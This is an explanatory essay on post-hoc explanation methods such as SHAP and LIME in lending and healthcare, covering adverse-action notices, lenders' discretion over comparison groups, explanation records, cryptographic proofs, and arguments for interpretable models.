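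The lender can therefore defend "high debt" as one of two reasons, but it would be hard to defend as the only one. Even the comparison that gives debt the larger share gives income a share three quarters as large, and an adequate income alone would have got her the loan. The lender can list both reasons. A lender with fifty factors and room for about four cannot list them all, so its choice of comparison group may decide which reasons the applicant sees. The order can matter too, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a US lender that relies on a credit bureau's score to disclose the key factors in order of importance.

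In a related example from Caraker and colleagues, a lender retrains a credit model 20 times with different random seeds, and SHAP ranks income as the top factor in about half the runs and debt-to-income ratio in the other half. They conclude that the reason in the notice is a coin flip. That may be a good objection to how the lender chooses models, but it does not make the notice inaccurate. Regulation B concerns the factors that this lender's model scored, and a notice can report them correctly even if a different seed would have produced a different model. That rule is another reason not to base notices on an average over many models.

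### When the lender chooses the explanation

The freedom to choose a comparison group would matter less if the lender and the applicant wanted the same thing. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that they often do not. Applied to the loan, their argument runs as follows:

1. The applicant wants to know whether she has grounds to contest the refusal. The lender wants the refusal to stand.
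2. For a complicated model, no single post-hoc explanation is the correct one. The result depends on the method, the baseline and the settings.
3. The lender chooses all of these, and usually the model too.
4. The applicant sees one explanation and cannot run the model, so she cannot tell what the other choices would have shown.
5. The lender can therefore pick an account that suits it, without a single false number.

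Suppose the model also uses postcodes, and one defensible baseline ranks the applicant's postcode among the top four factors while another ranks it fifth. A lender worried about a discrimination claim has a reason to prefer the second baseline. Explanations can also be deliberately manipulated, but this problem exists even without manipulation.

Bordt and colleagues still see a use for post-hoc explanation when developers want to improve their own model. These developers have no conflict of interest, because they gain nothing by fooling themselves. The paper also points out that an auditor who can examine the model directly hardly needs the lender's explanation.

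Their argument is weaker against counterfactual explanations. "With an adequate income you would have been accepted" is either true or false of the model, and anyone who can run the recorded version can check it. The lender still chooses which true statement to send. It might mention the income the applicant cannot easily raise and leave out the debt she could pay off. Requiring the lender to report every change to a single factor that would have reversed the decision would limit this choice, though this would work better for a model with two inputs than for one with fifty.

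### Prescribed methods, access and proofs

A regulator could remove much of the lender's discretion by prescribing the method, the baseline and the settings. Regulation B partly does this with its two comparison groups. If the commentary allowed comparison only with applicants who just passed, the applicant's notice would give low income as the reason and the lender could not substitute debt. But a prescribed method can still give a misleading answer, as SHAP did for the joint application whose score did not depend on debt. The lender can also still choose among models that predict equally well, and models A and B gave different main reasons with the same method and baseline.

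Giving someone independent access to the model is a stronger remedy, because that person can change an input and see what happens. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a dispute over a company's claim of secrecy can go to an authority or court. Under the Omnibus, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can now also obtain the AI Act documentation they need through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. But documents alone do not let an equality body test whether a postcode changes the score.

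The European Union gave its AI Office broader powers, and the office can order companies to provide access to their systems, explain them, and keep the data and documents needed to assess compliance. These powers cover systems built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines, so they will not normally apply to a lender's credit model.

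Auditors need access partly because an attribution can mislead them too. Caraker and colleagues consider audits that use SHAP to check whether a model relies on a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. If the proxy is correlated with a legitimate feature and about equally important, retraining the model can reverse which of the two SHAP ranks higher, and so reverse the audit's conclusion. They call such audits provably unreliable. Their proof concerns rankings across retrained models, so an auditor with access to the deployed model can avoid the problem by changing the postcode and rerunning that model. The auditor would need to test separately whether the legitimate feature carries the same information.

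Cryptography offers something to an applicant who will never get access. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party proves that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For an explanation, it could work like this:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that fixes the learned values without disclosing them.
2. It scores the applicant and computes the explanation with a stated method and settings.
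3. It sends her the explanation with a proof that both results came from the committed model and the stated calculation.
4. She, or an organisation acting for her, checks the proof with public software.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *ExpProof*, partly in response to Bordt and colleagues. They adapted LIME to make such proofs practical to compute, and tested the adapted version on neural networks and random forests. If the proof also covered the score behind the refusal, the lender could not use one model for decisions and a more presentable one for explanations.

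The proof would not show that LIME is faithful, that the neighbourhood was sensible or that the clerk entered the right debt. If the lender may choose its settings after seeing the results, it can pick the most convenient ones and still produce a valid proof. Proofs are therefore most useful when a regulator prescribes the calculation, because they can then show that the lender followed the rule.

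### What supervisors and policy writers want

Financial supervisors treat explainability mainly as a question of whether a bank understands and controls its models. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note that existing rules on model risk often require explainability only implicitly, and that current explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable. They suggest that supervisors could accept less explainable models that perform better, provided banks add safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, these safeguards might include limits on where the bank may use them or a floor on the calculated requirement.

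Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) take a stricter position in *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI. They want policy to distinguish ante hoc explanations, which come from the model's own form, from post-hoc ones, especially in high-risk uses. They would judge an explanation by whether people can understand it, which requires clarity and brevity, and whether it is technically accurate, which requires completeness and soundness. The paper covers traditional machine learning, not generative AI.

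The 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not specify any type or level of explanation. The European Parliament's 2023 amendments would have required providers to use all available technical means to make outputs interpretable, which Witzel and colleagues saw as progress. The final Article 13 returned almost word for word to the 2021 sentence. Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 distinguishes between an explanation read from the model and one computed by a separate method.

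All three writers are officers of PolyML, a machine-learning company, and an appendix to their paper presents a new technique for building explainable models. They have a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the distinction they propose is sound. It also addresses a problem that the supervisors' safeguards do not, because a capital floor protects a bank against errors in its models but does not help an applicant who receives the wrong reason for a refusal. At a minimum, the rules could require a lender to state in its notice whether the reasons come from the model itself or from a separate method and, if they come from a separate method, which method and comparison group it used.

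## How should an explainability module be built, and when is an interpretable model better?

Even if the lender's notice names the explanation method and the comparison group, nobody can check the explanation later unless the lender has also kept everything else that shaped it. The module should therefore save a versioned record of every explanation and never overwrite those records.

### The explanation record

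Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting feature attributions. Three items define the question: the model and output explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. Four describe the calculation: how it treats absent features, how it samples or chooses a path, which formal properties it has, and its seeds and approximations. The other three concern evidence: a randomisation check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the method's known weaknesses in that setting. Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

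They wrote it for research papers, so it omits some things that matter in a dispute, such as a link to the decision record, the version of the explanation software and the words the applicant received. A record for the refused applicant that includes these could look like this (the reference numbers are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision record | No. 20418, with its hash |
| Output explained | Refusal score of 0.80 |
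| Model | Version 3.1, hash of the model file, link to the development record |
| Features | Income and debt, prepared by version 2 of the input code |
| Method and software | Exact Shapley values, explanation software 1.4 |
| Baseline | Invented applicant with an adequate income and low debt, score 0.10 |
| Absent features | Take the baseline's values |
| Samples and seed | Both orders calculated, so no sampling and no seed |
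| Result | Low income +0.30, high debt +0.40 |
| Error in the sum | None (0.70 = 0.80 − 0.10) |
| Error for single changes | Adequate income: values imply 0.50, model gives 0.40. Low debt: values imply 0.40, model gives 0.30 |
| Stability | With a baseline group in which half have high debt: income 0.35, debt 0.20 |
| Randomisation check | Passed: random scores in the table gave different values |
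| Known weakness | Values do not give the effect of changing one fact |
| Text sent | "With an adequate income, or with low debt, we would have accepted your application." |

The errors for single changes are the most useful entry. They show that the values imply 0.50 where the model gives 0.40, so the values shouldn't be used to predict the effect of a higher income. The text sent to the applicant relies on the two reruns instead.

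Sarpong and Commey fill in their own checklist for a larger credit model with 14 inputs. They use 1,000 reference cases from the training data as the baseline and describe the TreeSHAP calculation as exact, with no sampling error. This is true only for those 1,000 cases. Another 1,000 could give different values, so the record should identify the ones used. The entry on weaknesses is better because it notes that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated and that the method understates their joint effect.

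### Requirements that a tester can check

A tester has no way to confirm a specification that reads "the model shall be interpretable". *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) breaks this requirement into smaller ones, each requiring the development software to save a particular item. For a classifier with counterfactual explanations, the items are the training and test data, the preparation steps, the selected features and the counterfactuals. The team tried this on a simple income classifier, using DiCE to generate the counterfactuals.

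This is a practical way to ensure the records exist, but it verifies little about the explanations, since software that saved a false counterfactual would still meet the requirement. The lender should add a requirement about content, for example that rerunning the recorded model on each saved counterfactual must give the recorded score. It should also test its record-keeping software. The tool Vonderhaar and colleagues used had no proper place for data preparation steps, so they had to record those steps as model parameters, which they acknowledge is incorrect.

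### From release to monitoring

Before release, the lender should plant dependences, such as the Tuesday effect, in copies of its model and set a pass mark in advance. For example, the module might have to rank the planted feature in its top three for 95 of 100 affected applications. The module should also omit that feature when explaining a copy trained without the effect, because some saliency methods marked the hospital tag almost as clearly in models that ignored it as in models that used it.

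The tests should include rerunning the model directly on realistic applications. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a developer can train a model to discriminate against real people while LIME and SHAP give innocent-looking explanations. The trick works because both methods run the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs, and the model can behave differently on those.

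If two methods disagree during testing, the survey suggests working through the possible causes in order:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and their treatment of absent features.
3. Rerun each method with many more samples to measure its approximation error.
4. Report a real disagreement only if none of these accounts for the difference.

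Once the model is in use, the lender has to decide when to compute explanations. The engineering guide *Explainability*, from the aai-institute, points to an example system in which users can request an explanation of any prediction. Explaining on request is enough while the lender can still run the model that made the decision. Where a dispute is likely, or a supplier may withdraw the model, the module should compute the explanation at decision time, which for most lenders means doing so for every refusal.

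A chatbot could present the result. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that answers questions about a result from records of its data sources and processing steps. Six users simulated by language models questioned it about learned definitions such as "Oscar-winning actor", and another language model marked the conversations. Average marks for correctness ranged from 4.2 to 5 out of 5, but no real people took part. A lender using such a chatbot would also need to store the conversations, because the chatbot mixes the records with the language model's general knowledge, and an applicant might act on a sentence that no record supports.

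After a model update, the old explanations should stay as they are. If someone asks for a new explanation of an old decision, the module should run the old model and save the result as a new record linked to the first. The lender therefore has to keep each model version for as long as people can contest its decisions.

To detect shifts, the module can explain the same set of applications every month with the same baseline. Because the applications don't change, any change in the explanations beyond the usual variation between reruns must come from the model or the software. A flag should prompt an investigation rather than be treated as proof of a fault, since correcting a fault would also change the explanations.

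### What a module costs

If the lender refuses one applicant in five, running LIME only on the refusals takes 10 million extra model runs a day, instead of the 50 million needed for all 10,000 applications.

If the lender keeps only the records, 10,000 a day at 5 kilobytes each take up about 18 gigabytes a year. Keeping every altered copy of every application as well would take about 7 terabytes a year for a model with fifty inputs, at eight bytes per number. The module can instead store the seed and the software version, and use them to generate the copies again.

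Privacy is harder to manage. Each record describes an applicant's finances, and a baseline group consists of other people's data, which the lender must keep for as long as it wants to reproduce the explanation. The lender can avoid this by using an invented applicant as the baseline. Interpretable models can also rely on other people's data. *Explainability* gives the nearest-neighbour method as an example of an interpretable model because it bases each prediction on the most similar past cases, so a full explanation of a refusal would consist of other borrowers' records.

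Explanations also disclose the model. Four well-chosen applications would reveal the lender's whole table, and companies worry that people will use such knowledge to copy or game the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that if people can game a system, its designers probably built it badly, since improving a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. This works for debt, because an applicant who pays off a loan to improve her score becomes a safer borrower. The argument is weaker for fraud detection, since fraudsters would send £8,999 if a bank disclosed that it checks transfers above £9,000.

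### The NHS proposal

Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, has worked out how explanations could fit into safety documents that the NHS already requires. His Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF) has five checkpoints:

- Before development is complete, global explanations help staff find hazards, which they enter in a hazard log.
- During testing, explanations of individual cases help show whether the model's outputs fit clinical knowledge.
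- Clinicians then try out the explanations to see whether they can use them.
- At release, a summary goes into the safety case, the document arguing that the remaining risks are acceptable.
- After release, staff monitor whether the explanations drift.

Each item of evidence has a version number and a link to a hash of the model or data. Because Gigiu treats explanations only as corroborating evidence, a strange explanation should be enough for a safety officer to open an entry in the hazard log, but the officer should not close the entry on the basis of a reassuring explanation alone.

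His worked example does not fully follow this. In a simulated system that predicts sepsis, SHAP shows that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and little on lactate or breathing rate, so staff record a hazard. They add data and retrain the model. The SHAP values are then better balanced, and LIME explanations match what clinicians expect. This match shows that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model. A better test would be to raise the lactate level in some patients' data and check whether the model's risk estimate rises.

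When Gigiu published the proposal in November 2025, nobody had tried it in a live NHS setting. He suggests a pilot in the AI Airlock, an existing UK scheme for medical AI, and wants hospitals to start with lower-risk uses such as help with documentation.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Much of this work is necessary because the explanation is separate from the model and can differ from it. Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should instead use an interpretable model, which provides its own explanation. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that always matched the original model would make that model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and its readers cannot tell when. Engineers looking for a fault must also troubleshoot two models instead of one.

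The lender's table has no such gap. Written as a formula, the applicant's score is

*0.10 + 0.20 (low income) + 0.30 (high debt) + 0.20 (both together) = 0.80*

The model performs this calculation itself, so an explanation record based on it would need no entry for error.

The claim that an explanation "must be wrong" applies to explanations meant to reproduce the whole model, but it is too strong for some others. "With an adequate income you would have scored 0.40" is true, though incomplete, and the lender can confirm it by running the model once.

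Another of Rudin's objections to incomplete explanations is that people often have to combine a score with facts the model never received. COMPAS, the commercial score used in US courts, does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. Similarly, a loan officer who learns that an applicant has a guarantor needs to know whether the score already reflects that. The officer can see from the table that it does not, but a single counterfactual about income would not mention guarantors.

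Complicated models also give people more chances to enter data incorrectly. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

Her main example of an alternative is a rule list from CORELS, an algorithm her group works on. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these conditions holds:

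1. The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
2. The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. The person has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. CORELS finds such a list by minimising

*share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules*

With *λ* = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list's false positive and false negative rates were similar to those of COMPAS. The extra factors in COMPAS may therefore add little, though this evidence comes from only one county. The list may still be unfair, but anyone can see that its first rule treats men and women differently, and can object to it.

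### Accuracy on tables

According to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), many practitioners hesitate to give up the accuracy of black boxes and prefer to explain them afterwards. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly for tabular data whose columns have a natural meaning. When she worked on predicting power grid failures in New York, switching algorithms on the same data changed the results by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

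Other research mostly supports her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older analysis by Hand in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining difference could matter a lot in lending or medicine, but newer interpretable models have narrowed it. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, learns a separate curve for each feature, and sometimes for pairs of features, and adds the results. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of random forests and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees.

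*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found almost no difference between an EBM and three less interpretable models on heart disease. The score was 0.8430 for both the EBM and XGBoost, 0.8439 for CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables. These gaps are all below 0.005, the threshold set in advance for a difference that matters. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took over 19 minutes.

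*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest benchmark of interpretable models, tested 16 methods on 216 datasets. It compared them only with one another, so it does not show when an interpretable model is better than other kinds of model. EBMs did best overall. On yes-or-no problems, such as whether a borrower will default, the other methods had no consistent ranking, and the properties of a dataset did not predict which would do best. A lender therefore has to train several and compare them. Some also take much longer to train. An algorithm that searches for the smallest accurate decision tree took about a hundred times as long as the ordinary method.

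For tabular data, anyone who wants to use a black box should therefore have to justify it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that any high-stakes decision needs a black box.

Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule would be easier to enforce, but a company could comply by reporting the accuracy of a carelessly built interpretable model, unless outsiders could try to build a better one.

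### Images, language and bought-in models

The evidence from tabular data does not extend to photographs, where Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages. She argues that developers can still make these models partly interpretable without losing accuracy, for instance by basing each prediction on similar stored cases. A doctor could then see which stored example the model had matched to a scan. But if a neural network computes the similarity, the doctor still cannot see why the two were matched.

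A rule list could not write the mortgage assistant's answers, but the bank could use readable rules to decide which mortgages suit a customer and a language model to put the result into words. The bank would still have to check that the words match the decision, but that is much easier than finding out whether the customer's age influenced a decision made by the language model.

A lender may be unable to read a model it buys, however simple, because the seller keeps it secret for commercial reasons. Rudin concludes from the documentation of COMPAS that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. But a company can hardly charge for each use of a model made of three rules that anyone can copy, and Rudin sees policy as the only way around this obstacle. Until policy changes, a buyer can negotiate a contract that includes the right to read the model, or at least to rerun it on altered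 inputs.

Some models that count as interpretable are too large to read. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, and notes that older algorithms may produce 200 conditions where five would do. An EBM with fifty features has at least fifty curves. For one applicant, it gives fifty numbers that add up exactly to the model's output. This explanation is correct, but a notice with four reasons would leave out the other forty-six. Rule lists do better because even a long one can give a short explanation when an early rule decides the case.

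### Interpretable models need records too

Someone who has only the formula of an interpretable model can use it to make predictions, but cannot check how its developers arrived at it. Vonderhaar and colleagues tested their approach on a simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The saved provenance showed them that they had to remove the empty entries and standardise the input. After doing both, they fitted the line again in Excel and got the same formula.

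The development record can also reveal that a model is accurate for the wrong reason. The heart disease study attributes reported accuracy to target leakage, which occurs when the inputs give away the answer. Suppose one input is a drug that doctors prescribe only after diagnosing heart disease. An EBM's curve would show that the drug matters to the prediction, but not whether patients were taking it before the diagnosis. Checking that would require knowing when and how the researchers collected the data.

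Decision records are just as necessary. If a clerk enters an applicant's low debt as high, even the most readable model will only give a correct explanation of a score based on wrong data. The lender also has to know which version of the model it used. Suppose it published its tables from before and after the June retraining but kept no decision records. The applicant could see that the old model scores people like her at 0.80 and the new one at 0.45, but nobody could establish which model had scored her.
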